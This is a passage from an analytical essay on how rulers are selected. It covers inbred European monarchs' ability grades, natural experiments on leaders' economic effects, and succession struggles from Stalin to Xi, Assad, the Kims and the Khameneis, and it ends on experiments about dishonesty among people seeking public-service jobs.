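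Woods's theory probably biased him against the result that Ottinger and Voigtländer found. He thought that marriages within successful dynasties produced better rulers, so he had a reason to grade inbred kings too generously. A 1906 review of his earlier book, The Spectator's *A Study in Heredity*, reports that he thought intermarriage could not be blamed for the decline of certain royal lines. Asdell (1948) later re-examined Woods's grades using proper coefficients of inbreeding and, as Ottinger and Voigtländer recount, found that Woods had still given the more inbred rulers lower grades.

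The same review calls the view that Woods rejected "the popular notion", so some of the historians he relied on may have believed that intermarriage ruined dynasties and described inbred kings more harshly because of it. Ottinger and Voigtländer consider this bias unlikely, because biologists took decades to accept that inbreeding harms people. The bias could still have affected the grades somewhat, but not the changes in territory or urban population.

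Others have repeated the grading. In the 1930s, the psychologist Edward Thorndike had several assistants grade more than 300 members of the European nobility. Their grades for intellect correlated at 0.73 to 0.82 with one another and with Woods's. More recently, a research assistant used encyclopedias to grade 171 rulers, without using Woods as a direct source. The assistant's grades matched Woods's in 98 cases and were the opposite in 20, a moderate correlation of 0.52. The encyclopedias may also share errors with the histories Woods read, which this comparison would not reveal.

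### The grades for virtue

Woods's 1906 book gave 832 members of royal families one score from 1 to 10 for intellect and another for morals. In 1913, he tried to leave moral traits out of his grades for ability. The 1906 moral grades look more relevant to whether a leader would be benign or malign, but they are much harder to use.

One reason is the halo effect. Thorndike's *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920) describes how people who think well of someone in one respect tend to rate him highly in others. Woods graded both ability and virtue himself, mostly from the same biographical dictionaries. If his able royals also got high marks for virtue, that could be because the two go together, or because he and the biographers admired successful people.

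It is also unclear what the moral grades measure. In a review of the 1913 book, Thorndike criticized Woods for assuming that traits such as kindness and chastity pass from parent to child as single units. These two traits don't always occur together, since a faithful husband can still order a massacre. Kindness matters far more than chastity for judging how someone would use unchecked power, but a single grade for morals could easily confuse the two.

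A 1983 study by the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, summarized in his *Abstracts 1-199*, compared 342 hereditary monarchs from 14 European nations with their parents, grandparents and predecessors. It took into account how closely they were related and how many years their lives overlapped. Intelligence passed down the generations as one would expect if it were genetic, while morality followed the pattern one would expect if monarchs learned it from role models. Woods, by contrast, had attributed more than half of the formation of moral character to inheritance.

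Simonton's result suggests that assessments of intellect and virtue measure at least partly different things, since the two were passed down through families differently. It also means inbreeding is probably no use for testing the effects of virtue, because it works through genes and would not produce much variation in a trait that people mainly learn.

In a later paper on the same number of monarchs, Simonton found that the most moral and the least moral rulers were more famous than those in between. The number of significant events during a reign accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in fame, and events the ruler could not control counted about as much as those he could. Biographers therefore probably write the most about very good rulers, very bad rulers and rulers who lived through wars. The moral grades may be a reasonable record of royal reputations, but we can't use them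 to tell whether abler rulers were kinder.

### Leaders who died in office

Natural experiments are also possible in modern countries without hereditary rulers. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied leaders since the Second World War who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy, so if growth changes unusually sharply afterwards, in either direction, the leader was probably affecting it.

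Jones and Olken found that growth did change, most strongly when autocrats died. Ottinger and Voigtländer summarize the change in autocracies as about 2.1 percentage points of growth. In a 2011 paper, Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol extended the data back to 1875 and found that growth fell especially sharply after the unexpected loss of an educated leader.

Only the timing of the leader's death is random, though. The elite still chooses the successor, perhaps with the state of the economy in mind, and the death of a powerful autocrat can itself cause disruption. Jones and Olken also had no separate measure of a leader's quality, so they had to infer it from growth. The main advantage of the European study is that it has grades for the rulers themselves.

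*Leader Value Added* (2020), by William Easterly and Steven Pennings, adapts a method economists use to estimate how much individual teachers contribute to their pupils' results. It argues that average growth under a leader is a poor guide to what he contributed. Growth varies a lot from year to year because of commodity prices, weather, wars and errors in the statistics, so a leader who is in office for eight good years may just have been lucky.

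In its simplest form, the share of unusual growth that one should credit to a leader is

V / (V + N/T),

where V is the variance of leaders' true contributions, N is the variance of yearly growth from all other causes, and T is the leader's years in office. Suppose leaders' contributions have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, other causes have a standard deviation of 5, and a dictator rules for ten years. The share is 1/(1 + 25/10), or about 0.29. If his country grew 3 points a year faster than normal, the best estimate of his contribution is therefore only about 0.9 points.

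Both papers could be right. Leaders can matter on average even if we can rarely tell which ones were responsible for the growth they presided over. Ottinger and Voigtländer's average effect draws on hundreds of reigns, so the noise in any single reign affects it less. But the difficulty of judging individual leaders is a good reason to be sceptical when people cite one fast-growing dictatorship as proof that its ruler was exceptionally able, or that the system that chose him works.

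### Growth and war under heirs and queens

In *The Logic of Hereditary Rule* (2017), Timothy Besley and Marta Reynal-Querol compared economic growth under hereditary and other leaders, using data from 1875 onwards. Growth was higher under hereditary leaders where constraints on the leader were weak. They argue this is because a ruler who expects his family to keep power has more reason to care about the distant future. He may invest in a port that will pay off under his grandson, whereas a general who expects a coup next year may prefer to take the money now.

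Ottinger and Voigtländer describe this evidence as correlational. Many of the unconstrained leaders who did not inherit power took over after coups or civil wars, and their countries might have grown slowly under anyone. Even if the explanation is correct, it concerns rulers' incentives rather than their character, and a king who builds up the country for his grandson has no obvious reason to spare dissidents.

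Oeindrila Dube and S. P. Harish used another accident of birth in *Queens* (2020), a study of European monarchs. A woman was more likely to inherit if the previous monarch's first child was a girl, and the sex of a first child is random. Dube and Harish found that states were at war more often under queens than under kings.

Queens may not have been more aggressive by temperament. Unmarried queens were attacked more often than unmarried kings, plausibly because their neighbours thought them weak. Married queens were more likely to attack than married kings, which Dube and Harish attribute partly to husbands who helped them govern. Even when chance decides who rules, what happens next also depends on how other people treat the ruler and who is available to help.

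### What birth selects for

Succession by birth order does not favour ruthless people the way a power struggle may, but it does not screen out dangerous heirs either. If one heir in twenty were malign, the chance of at least one malign ruler in ten successions would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

A bad king could also last a long time. The average reign in the European data was 19 years, and the longest was 60. Simonton studied 25 long-reigning absolute monarchs and found that some kinds of military and diplomatic success peaked around age 42, so even an able king might rule long past his peak.

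Heirs are not a random sample of humanity, though. Many dynasties began with a man who took the throne by force. If Simonton is right that monarchs learn their morals from role models, a founder's son might pick up some of his father's ruthlessness even though he didn't need it to gain power. The choice of heir in modern Syria, North Korea and Iran also depended more on the preferences of fathers or senior insiders than it does under primogeniture, so those heirs' characters are less a matter of chance.

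The European evidence suggests that a hereditary ruler's intellect mattered most where no parliament could restrain him. The same is plausibly true of his kindness or cruelty, since a parliament that can refuse to fund a foolish war can usually refuse to fund a cruel one. Nobody has tested this as Ottinger and Voigtländer did for intellect.

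## Case histories of struggle, purge and inheritance

Many of Europe's kings ruled by accident of birth, but other people chose most modern autocrats, or at least agreed to them. Detailed histories are useful for tracing how this selection works because they can show who those people were, what they knew about the candidate, what he did to his rivals, and how he treated everyone else once in power. A dataset might record only that the Soviet leadership changed in 1953 and 1964, whereas memoirs and party records describe who won over the generals and the secret police.

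Famous cases are a poor guide to how often each kind of succession happens. Stalin and Mao have dozens of biographers partly because so many people died under them. The ruling party of Laos has replaced its leader several times since 1991 without bloodshed, and few foreigners could name any of the leaders involved. Hindsight also distorts the record, because writers know what Stalin went on to do and look harder for cruelty in his youth than they would in a forgotten rival's.

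Communist parties also keep their internal disputes secret. In his 2022 book *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, Joseph Torigian, a scholar of elite politics, compared the struggles after the deaths of Stalin and Mao. *Elite CCP Power Struggles*, an interview with him by Schneider (2023), warns readers to read the available material very carefully and to remember how much outsiders don't know.

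### Stalin and the warning about him

In April 1922 the Bolshevik leaders made Stalin general secretary, a job that looked mostly administrative. They had worked with him for years and knew him as a diligent organizer who had been quick to order executions during the civil war. His office recommended people for posts across the country, including the provincial party secretaries. Those secretaries had a large say in who attended party congresses, the congresses elected the Central Committee, and the Central Committee confirmed the general secretary. The historian Robert Daniels called this a "circular flow of power". By appointing enough secretaries, Stalin could gradually fill the bodies that were supposed to supervise him.

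Lenin, who was seriously ill, seems to have noticed the danger. In notes dating from December 1922 and January 1923, he doubted that Stalin would always use his power with enough caution. He also called Stalin too rude and suggested replacing him with someone more patient and considerate. (The historian Stephen Kotkin doubts that Lenin dictated these notes, but party leaders at the time treated them as genuine.)

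In May 1924, four months after Lenin's death, party leaders had his notes warning about Stalin's character read to congress delegates. Selectors seldom get such a direct warning about a candidate, but they kept Stalin anyway. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev argued for keeping him, largely because they were more afraid of Leon Trotsky, who had led the Red Army. They focused on which man threatened them rather than how each would treat the country, and they misjudged the threat, as Stalin had them both shot in 1936.

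Stalin at first let his rivals live. He allowed Zinoviev and Kamenev back into the party in 1928 after they recanted, and he deported Trotsky in 1929. The mass killing of party officials came later, when nobody could remove him. The police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938. Khrushchev later said that 98 of the 139 full and candidate members of the 1934 Central Committee had been shot, most of them in those two years.

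Lenin's notes suggest that some of Stalin's faults were visible early, so his rise was partly a selection effect. He turned on his colleagues only after a delay, which suggests that constraints on his power also mattered. The party may not have had a benign alternative in 1924, since Trotsky had openly defended terror during the civil war.

### The removal of Beria

Stalin named no heir. When he died in March 1953, a handful of men in the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, divided his powers among themselves. All of them had helped carry out his repressions. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the security police, frightened the others most.

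Beria also introduced some of the mildest policies of that spring. He proposed an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners, banned torture in interrogations, and dropped the case against a group of mostly Jewish doctors whom Stalin's police had accused of murder plots. He may have wanted popularity, or hoped to shift the blame for earlier crimes onto Stalin. Policies during a power struggle are weak evidence of character. Someone who judged the contenders only by their policies in those months might have picked Beria as the most humane, although he had organized mass executions and deportations.

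Nikita Khrushchev quietly won over the other members of the Presidium. In June, army officers under Marshal Georgy Zhukov arrested Beria at a meeting, and a secret court had him shot in December. The plotters needed the army because Beria's own men guarded the Kremlin.

In June 1957 a majority of the Presidium tried to dismiss Khrushchev. He insisted that only the Central Committee could do so, and Zhukov used military aircraft to bring its members to Moscow, where they backed him. Unlike the losers of earlier struggles, Khrushchev's opponents were not killed. Vyacheslav Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia, and Georgy Malenkov went to run a power station in Kazakhstan. Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov four months later, having seen that a popular marshal could help decide a leadership struggle.

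Torigian argues that personal prestige, old antagonisms, underhand manoeuvring and violence shaped both successions, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Talk*. He disagrees with a common explanation, reported in New Books Network's *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (a summary of his book), that such outcomes are victories for inner-party democracy, in which reformers won the argument under rules that kept the army and secret police out. The political scientist Victor Shih, in a review also titled *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, singles out two factors as decisive: a leader's prestige and his ability to mobilize the agencies of coercion.

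The events of 1953 support Torigian well, since Beria was arrested before the wider party held any vote. The events of 1957 are more mixed, because Zhukov's help mattered but Khrushchev had also spent four years appointing provincial secretaries, many of whom sat on the Central Committee. A man can gain prestige by winning battles and a following by handing out jobs, however kind he is and whatever he intends to do with power.

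Khrushchev was far less murderous than Stalin. In 1956 he denounced many of Stalin's crimes to a party congress, and his government released large numbers of political prisoners. But he also sent tanks into Hungary that year, in fighting that killed about 2,500 Hungarians, and in 1962 soldiers shot striking workers in Novocherkassk. A violent struggle among Stalin's accomplices had produced a milder ruler than the one they had served. The survivors had lived in fear of Stalin themselves, so they had a selfish reason to want a less dangerous system.

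### Khrushchev's retirement and the choice of Gorbachev

By 1964 Khrushchev's colleagues were tired of his constant reorganizations and his insults. Leonid Brezhnev and others won over the head of the KGB, the security police, and waited until Khrushchev went on holiday to the Black Sea. In October they called him back to Moscow and told him to resign, and he retired on a pension. He reportedly told a colleague that his real achievement was that they could remove him just by telling him to go, which nobody would have dared to do with Stalin.

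The plotters' decision to spare Khrushchev fits the killing game from the formal models, in which victors spare rulers who spared others. It also fits the simpler explanation that none of them wanted to revive the killing of party leaders. Vladimir Semichastny, the KGB chief, later claimed that Brezhnev had first raised having Khrushchev killed. Semichastny was not a neutral witness, because Brezhnev had since demoted him. If his story is true, the peaceful outcome depended partly on what Semichastny was willing to do.

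The handover of March 1985 was calmer still. Three elderly leaders had died within two and a half years, and the Politburo wanted someone healthy. It chose Mikhail Gorbachev, aged 54, the day after Konstantin Chernenko's death. The members knew him well. He had run the Stavropol region, worked in the Moscow leadership since 1978, and had the support of Yuri Andropov, a former KGB chief who had helped to suppress the Hungarian uprising. Nothing in that career suggested he would give up the party's monopoly on power.

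Gorbachev freed political prisoners, allowed contested elections, and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989 without sending troops to save them. Soviet soldiers did kill demonstrators in Tbilisi in 1989 and civilians in Baku in 1990 and Vilnius in 1991, although he denied ordering the violence in Tbilisi and Vilnius. He left office at the end of 1991 as the Soviet Union dissolved. He is probably the best example of a party hierarchy promoting someone who proved relatively benign once he held great power.

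The Politburo had not been looking for restraint when it chose Gorbachev, and from its members' point of view the choice was a disaster. Selectors who cannot see how a candidate would act with nobody above him can miss restraint as well as cruelty. Later selectors may try to correct the mistake. An October 2025 article in Deccan Herald reports that Xi Jinping has called the choice of Gorbachev a fatal Soviet error, and that he will almost surely require loyalty to himself and his agenda in any successor. A party that screens against another Gorbachev would probably reject some of its more humane candidates along with the incompetent ones.

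### Mao's heirs

For most of his rule, Mao could choose his successor and change his mind. Liu Shaoqi was the expected heir until the Cultural Revolution. The party expelled him in 1968, and he died in detention the next year after brutal treatment. In 1969 the party wrote Marshal Lin Biao into its constitution as Mao's successor. Lin died two years later in a plane crash in Mongolia, apparently while fleeing after a breach with Mao. Mao then promoted Wang Hongwen, a former factory security official in his thirties, but lost confidence in him too.

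The Chinese party later taught that these conflicts were part of a "two-line struggle" between correct and incorrect policies, an account that suits the winners because it implies they won by having better ideas. Torigian argues in the Democracy Paradox podcast episode *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023) that people still see the history this way because it is the story the Chinese tell.

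In *Coalitions of the Weak* (2022), Shih offers a different account of Mao's later appointments. Mao replaced senior officials who had wide networks with people who could not easily threaten him: veterans with a stain on their political past, who needed his protection, and radicals with little experience and few friends in the army. Anyone with a strong following might have resisted him, as some colleagues had begun to do after the Great Leap Forward. This resembles the loyalty-competence trade-off, except that Mao seems to have cared less about an official's ability than about the size of his following.

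Mao's final choice of successor was Hua Guofeng, who had worked in the region around Mao's home village and had become minister of public security. When Mao died in September 1976, Hua had the titles but little standing of his own. He allied with Marshal Ye Jianying and Wang Dongxing, who commanded the leaders' bodyguards. Within a month they arrested Mao's widow, Jiang Qing, and three other radicals, including Wang Hongwen, before calling the Politburo together.

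Deng Xiaoping returned to office in 1977 and gradually pushed Hua aside, even though Hua headed the party, the government and the military commission. Torigian thinks the two men differed much less on policy than official histories suggest when they cast Deng as a reformer and Hua as a stubborn Maoist. Hua also favoured foreign technology and faster growth. In Torigian's account, Deng won largely because older officials and generals respected his record in the revolution. If he is right, seniority mattered far more than policy in deciding who led, and China's later reforms were partly a lucky by-product.

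Deng treated Hua gently. Hua gave up his last top posts in 1981 but kept a seat on the Central Committee until 2002. Deng's restraint towards defeated colleagues was a poor guide to how he would treat the public. He oversaw reforms that greatly reduced poverty, but he had also helped run the 1957 campaign against "rightists", and in 1989 he backed the use of the army against protesters in Beijing, where soldiers killed hundreds of people and possibly many more.

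### Term and age norms from Jiang to Xi

Deng and his colleagues had lived under an ageing ruler whom nobody could force to retire, and they wanted to avoid another. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two five-year terms. But the presidency was the weakest of the three top posts, and the party constitution set no such limit for the other two, the general secretary and the chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

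Age limits for China's top leaders were informal and began partly as a way to remove rivals. In 1997 Jiang Zemin's side used a retirement age of 70 to remove Qiao Shi, a rival aged 72, while Jiang stayed on at 71. At the next party congress, in 2002, the limit fell to 68, which excluded another rival, Li Ruihuan, who was 68. Jiang retired as general secretary that year but kept control of the military commission for two more years. Hu Jintao followed the retirement norm more fully, handing over the party and the military commission together in 2012 and the presidency the following spring.

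These norms gave ambitious officials a timetable. Xi joined the Politburo Standing Committee in 2007 at 54. Deccan Herald notes that this promotion marked him as a favourite for the top job. The party had polled several hundred senior officials that year on who should enter the Politburo. Xi was the son of a revolutionary, had governed coastal provinces without much scandal, and was acceptable to both Jiang's circle and Hu's. He also had few obvious followers in Beijing, so he looked like a safe compromise.

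Shih's book suggests why the selectors' mistake was so hard to correct. He argues that the founding generation continued to favour weak successors after Mao's death, which left the party with two generations of leaders who lacked strong networks. Such leaders pose little danger to their patrons, but they are also less able to resist a colleague who starts taking power from them. By choosing safe men one at a time, the party may have weakened the group that would have to restrain the next leader.

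Xi dismantled the norms in stages. Before the 2017 congress, the party replaced its polls with interviews, some of which Xi conducted himself. The congress then put no plausible heir on the Standing Committee. In March 2018 the legislature abolished the presidential term limit, with two of nearly three thousand votes against. Jiang and Hu were still alive, but Jiang was 91, and Xi had already jailed or sidelined many of their allies.

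At the 2022 congress Xi took a third term as general secretary at 69. Two Standing Committee members, Li Keqiang and Wang Yang, had to leave at 67, although the old norm would have allowed them to stay. General Zhang Youxia kept his Politburo seat at 72. The age norm no longer bound Xi, who could cite age or ignore it as he chose. The norms had lasted through only two clear handovers, and Deng had personally approved both leaders who followed them.

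### The purges of 2025 and 2026

Xi's control of appointments did not stabilize the top leadership. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, the second-ranking vice-chairman of the military commission, along with eight other generals. Reuters' *China's Communist Party Replaces 11 Elite Members* (2025) describes him as a supposed confidant of Xi from their years in Fujian, and the first serving general on the commission to be purged since the Cultural Revolution. Zhang Youxia, whom Xi had exempted from the age norm, was purged next.

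The Central Committee's attendance figures show how far the purges had spread by its next plenum, in October 2026.

| | Full members | Alternates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected in 2022 | 205 | 171 | 376 |
| Attended in October 2025 | 168 | 147 | 315 |
| Attended in October 2026 | 162 | 117 | 279 |

The 2026 plenum confirmed the expulsion of 33 people. Sixteen of them were from the military, according to El País' *Xi Jinping refuerza la disciplina en el Partido Comunista de China*. Those expelled included Zhang and Ma Xingrui, a former party chief of Xinjiang. Counting He, three sitting Politburo members had been ousted in one term, the highest number since 1980 according to The Straits Times' *China's Communist Party conclave on toughening discipline sees record expulsions, absences* (2026). Of the seven people who joined the military commission in 2022, only Xi and Zhang Shengmin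 remain active. Zhang Shengmin, whom the plenum promoted to the Politburo, made his name investigating corruption in the army rather than commanding troops.

The attendance figures exaggerate the purge somewhat. ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026) notes that not every absent member has been expelled or investigated, and the party fills vacancies among full members by promoting alternates. Two direct estimates are fairly close. In The Straits Times' *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*, Chen Gang, a researcher in Singapore, estimates that the party has expelled about a fifth of the full members. The Spanish news agency EFE cites a South China Morning Post count in which 35 of the 205 full members, or 17 percent, had been investigated or had lost their seats in the legislature.

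Observers disagree about the purpose of the purge. The party says that corruption would destroy it, and that Xi's authority has finally made a thorough clean-up possible. Chen agrees that the corruption is serious. He concludes that it must be entrenched, because the fallen officials were promoted in 2022, after ten years of Xi's campaign against it. But he also thinks the expulsions are preparation for a fourth term for Xi in 2027.

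Others put more weight on obedience. Anthony Saich of Harvard told the newspaper that Xi controls the centre but is frustrated by local officials who pretend to comply. Xi has complained publicly about "two-faced" officials and about orders that nobody carries out properly. Xulio Ríos, a Spanish specialist on China, argues in the EFE article that the campaign is about more than removing political opponents, although Xi may also use it for that.

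In a Wall Street Journal newsletter that Mint republished in October 2026, the Stanford scholar Wu Guoguang describes "sub-Xi factions", rival groups of Xi's protégés who are competing for posts before the next congress. Some of these groups have sought allies in retired leaders' networks. Wu thinks this explains the fall of Huang Qifan, a 74-year-old former mayor of Chongqing who had outlasted two disgraced bosses and knew people in several camps.

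Xi would have little reason to remove He Weidong if he were only finishing off his predecessors' factions. Real corruption, rivalry among protégés and an ageing ruler's suspicion could each explain his removal. All three may have contributed, because almost any senior official in a corrupt army is guilty of something, and whoever wants him gone can report it. Outsiders cannot see the evidence in these cases, so they can't tell how investigators choose their targets.

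On any of these readings, Xi's choices turned out badly by his own standards. He had known some of these men for decades and had more freedom to choose than any Chinese leader since Mao, yet he later decided that many were corrupt or disloyal. Either he misjudged them or they changed in office. A party committee is unlikely to be good at finding kind people if a ruler with that much information cannot reliably find loyal generals.

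The purges also affect who rises next. Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt of the University of Zurich says in The Straits Times that officials now risk punishment both for mistakes and for doing nothing, so they focus on looking busy and reporting the numbers their superiors want. That favours people who are good at displaying loyalty, whatever they privately believe.

Nobody has emerged as Xi's heir before the congress in the second half of 2027, when he will be 74. EFE reports that Ríos is watching Ding Xuexiang, a 64-year-old member of the Standing Committee, but sees no conclusive sign that Xi has picked him. Researchers at the Asia Society attribute the delay to the crown-prince problem, since an heir would gain power that Xi could not fully control. The Deccan Herald article suggests that the successor could be an official born in the 1970s, because Xi's present colleagues will probably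 be too old. Shih expects Xi to keep several possible successors, who would compete in what he calls low-grade power struggles. Xi would choose among candidates who had risen through party promotion, but if he died before choosing, they might have to fight each other for the position.

### The eye doctor in Damascus

Hafez al-Assad of Syria left much less to chance. When he died in June 2000, parliament immediately lowered the minimum age for a president from 40 to 34, his son Bashar's age. The ruling party and the army nominated Bashar, and he won 97 percent of the vote in a referendum with no other candidate. Senior figures such as Mustafa Tlass, the defence minister, kept their jobs and avoided a fight over the succession.

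Many Syrians and foreigners expected Bashar to reform the country. He had trained in London, headed a computer society and spoke about modernization. For some months the government allowed more freedom. It released hundreds of political prisoners, and people discussed politics openly in private homes. This period became known as the Damascus Spring. By the autumn of 2001 the police had arrested its leading figures.

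Historians disagree about whether Bashar al-Assad wanted reform but gave in to his father's old guard, or never intended much reform. Pressure from the old guard is a weaker explanation for the violence that began in 2011, since he had replaced many of those men by 2005. He stayed in power until December 2024, when rebels took Damascus and he fled to Moscow.

Bashar al-Assad's medical training misled people. It showed that he was intelligent, had lived abroad and had once expected an ordinary career, but it gave little indication of what he would do if his family's hold on power were threatened, which he had never experienced. His older brother Basil, a soldier whom their father had groomed for years to succeed him, might have behaved just as badly in 2011, so birth order may have mattered less than the security state that either son would have inherited. Bashar never had to fight for the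 presidency, so he is a strong counterexample to the idea that only power struggles put dangerous men in charge.

### Three generations of Kims

In North Korea's second succession, Kim Jong Il could choose among several sons, and the little evidence available suggests that he cared about temperament. He passed over his eldest, Kim Jong Nam, whom Japanese officials had caught entering Japan on a false passport in 2001. Kenji Fujimoto, a Japanese chef who worked for the family, wrote that Kim Jong Il considered his second son too soft and preferred the third, Kim Jong Un. If this one man's recollection is accurate, Kim Jong Il selected directly for toughness, which a fixed rule of birth order would not have done.

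Kim Jong Un was in his late twenties when he took over in December 2011, after barely a year as the public heir. He had attended school in Switzerland, and some foreigners hoped, as they had with Assad, that this would make him more open. In 2013 he had his uncle Jang Song Thaek executed, although Jang had helped manage the succession. In 2017 two women killed Kim Jong Nam at Kuala Lumpur airport by smearing a nerve agent on his face. The United States and South Korea blamed the North Korean government, which denied it.

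Kim Jong Un inherited power but still had an incentive to kill his half-brother, who lived abroad and was dangerous mainly because of his birth. Kim was just as harsh with officials from outside the family. South Korean researchers estimated in 2016 that he had ordered about 340 executions in his first five years.

Attention has now turned to his daughter, whom outsiders call Kim Ju Ae and believe to be about 13. International Business Times' *Kim Jong Un's Daughter Ju Ae Emerges as North Korea's Likely Heir* describes how South Korea's National Intelligence Service grew more confident that she would succeed him. In 2024 the agency thought she was training for the succession, and in February 2026 it told lawmakers that her father seemed to be designating her as his successor. North Korean media showed her firing a pistol in March, and in April the agency cited images of her driving a tank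 as further evidence. By September it said he had effectively designated her.

The agency bases this view on her public activities and the protocol officials follow around her, according to Associated Press' *South Korea trying to learn if Kim Jong Un has a son* (2026). This evidence is indirect, and some South Korean lawmakers think it is too early to be sure because her father is only 42. The agency's record on North Korea is also uneven. In 2016 South Korean officials said Kim had executed the army's chief of staff, who reappeared alive a few months later. Yonhap's *N. Korean leader believed to have child younger than his known daughter* (2026) reports that in December the agency was still checking whether she has an older brother, but thought he could not succeed Kim even if he exists.

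If the agency is right, one man has chosen the next ruler of a nuclear state before anyone could know what she will be like as an adult. A young heir is convenient for him because she has decades to wait and no following of her own. Her upbringing, which already includes attending missile launches and military parades, will probably shape her character more than any selection does.

### From father to son in the Islamic Republic

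The main task of Iran's Assembly of Experts is to choose the supreme leader. Its 88 members are all clerics, and the public elects them from a vetted list. The 1979 revolution overthrew a monarchy, so its leaders had a particular reason to avoid inheritance.

In 1985 Iran's Assembly of Experts chose Ayatollah Hossein-Ali Montazeri as the first heir to Ruhollah Khomeini. Montazeri lost that position because he protested in writing when the government executed thousands of political prisoners in 1988. Khomeini forced him to step aside in March 1989 and died a few months later. In China, Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang fell in the late 1980s for a similar reason, as party elders considered them too soft on protesters.

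These three careers are some of the clearest evidence that selection near the top can work against decent candidates. All three men had already risen very high, so their systems had not screened out every humane candidate earlier. They lost their positions when a crisis forced them to reveal their views while someone above them could still remove them. Gorbachev had no such superior by the time he faced mass protests. Three well-known cases cannot show how common this is, and other heirs may have had the same doubts and kept quiet.

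Montazeri's removal left the post open to Ali Khamenei. *Iran's new leader, still silent, was elevated by the Revolutionary Guards* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) recounts that the politician Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani told the Assembly in 1989 that Khomeini, on his deathbed, had whispered Khamenei's name to him. The members had no way to check this. Khamenei then ruled for 36 years, and his security forces repeatedly killed protesters.

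On 28 February 2026 an American and Israeli strike killed Ali Khamenei, and eight days later the Assembly of Experts elected his son Mojtaba, aged 56. RFE/RL's *Mojtaba Khamenei Follows In Father's Footsteps As Iran's New Supreme Leader* reports that the Assembly described its method as "merit selection". Mojtaba had never held a formal government office and ranked fairly low as a cleric, but he had spent two decades in his father's office coordinating between the clergy and the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force. Supporters argued that these ties made him the best person to keep order during a war.

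Hafezi and McDowall's sources, all unnamed insiders, say the Guards forced the choice through. The Guards expected Mojtaba to be more pliant than his father and to back their hardline policies. They contacted members of the Assembly directly and, according to one former official, threatened Mojtaba's critics. Some clerics disliked the appearance of a hereditary succession, and their resistance delayed the announcement by hours.

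Bombing had forced the Assembly to move, and some members did not hear about the meeting. One member said that the Assembly had reached its two-thirds quorum and that 85 to 90 percent of those present had backed Mojtaba. If the minimum of 59 attended, only about 50 to 53 of the 88 members voted for him.

His selection therefore combined several routes. Birth and his father's office made him a candidate, an institution gave the choice its legal form, and the Guards, an armed organization, reportedly decided the outcome. They knew him better than most of the voters did, and they seem to have chosen him because he was useful to them. This resembles a ruling committee's preference for a safe colleague, except that the Guards were armed and fighting a war.

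He is hard to judge as a ruler because nobody outside can confirm how much he rules. He was injured in the strike that killed his father and has not appeared in public since, even in a recording. In July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) reported that a group of military, religious and civilian figures was leading the country's decision-making. Digi24's *Cine conduce cu adevărat Iranul* reports the German scholar Reinhard Schulze's view in late November that six men, with backgrounds mostly in the Guards and security services, make the important decisions and use the leader's religious authority to legitimize them. Schulze is assessing informal power and does not claim to prove that a secret council exists.

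Hamidreza Azizi, in *Tehran Games* (December 2026), thinks instead that Mojtaba is consolidating power. His main evidence is that Mohsen Rezaei, a 72-year-old former commander of the Guards, was appointed in August to run the Supreme National Security Council. Azizi regards Rezaei as Mojtaba's representative on war and peace, whereas Schulze counts him among the six. Written statements in Mojtaba's name cannot establish who made the appointment. Iran's harder line since March is equally ambiguous, because a government at war with the country that killed its leader might have taken it under almost anyone.

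## Experiments and personality ratings on who seeks power and what power does

We can't know how Bashar al-Assad would have behaved if he had stayed in London as an eye doctor instead of becoming Syria's ruler. Experiments with ordinary people can get closer to answering this kind of question. Researchers can measure students' honesty before the students choose a career, or draw lots to decide who gets power over other people's money. Because drawing lots makes the two groups alike on average, any difference in their conduct must come from the power and not from the kind of person who seeks it.

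### Who wants a government job

Except for heirs, most supreme leaders first had to want a career in politics, the army or the state. *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2017) examined which Indian students wanted to work for the government. The students rolled dice, reported their own results and could earn more by lying. Nobody could prove that a particular roll was false, but the researchers could compare each student's total with what luck would produce. Forty-two honest rolls add up to 147 on average, and only about one honest student in a hundred would get more than 173.

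Students who cheated at dice were more likely to want government jobs, and students who showed more concern for others were less likely to. According to The College Fix's *Students who cheat more likely to want government jobs, study finds*, a news report on the working paper, more than a third of the students had dice totals in the top 1 percent of the predicted range. Apparent cheats were 6.3 percent more likely to want government work, a fairly small difference. Cheating at dice also predicted corrupt behaviour among serving officials, so the task seems to measure something that matters outside the laboratory.

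Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found the opposite pattern in Denmark, where more honest people preferred public service. CPH Post's *Finance sector attracts dishonest students, study finds* (2019) describes their game. A student silently guessed a dice roll, saw the result, and only then reported the guess. Honest students are right one time in six on average. If a group claims to be right a share w of the time, it must be misreporting a share (w − 1/6)/(5/6) of its wrong guesses. A group that claims to be right half the time is therefore misreporting 40 percent of its wrong guesses. This works better for groups than for one student, who may have been lucky.

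The dishonest Danes cared more about money and preferred better-paid jobs in the private sector. Hanna and Wang have a simple model of who applies that can help explain why the two countries differ. In it, a person takes the civil service exam if

k + g(P, C) − e(A) > f(A).

Here k is the fixed reward of a government job, and g is an extra reward that depends on how much the person cares about others (P) and how corrupt he is willing to be (C). The effort of passing the exam is e, which is lower for more able people, and f is what someone of ability A could earn in the private sector.

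Suppose k is 8, e is 2 and f is 10 for two equally able students, so each applies if the extra reward is more than 4. In a corrupt system, the dishonest student expects bribes worth 6, while the honest one expects only 3 from serving the public in an office that barely functions, so only the dishonest student applies. In a clean system there are no bribes, and the honest student expects 5 because the work does some good, so only the honest student applies.

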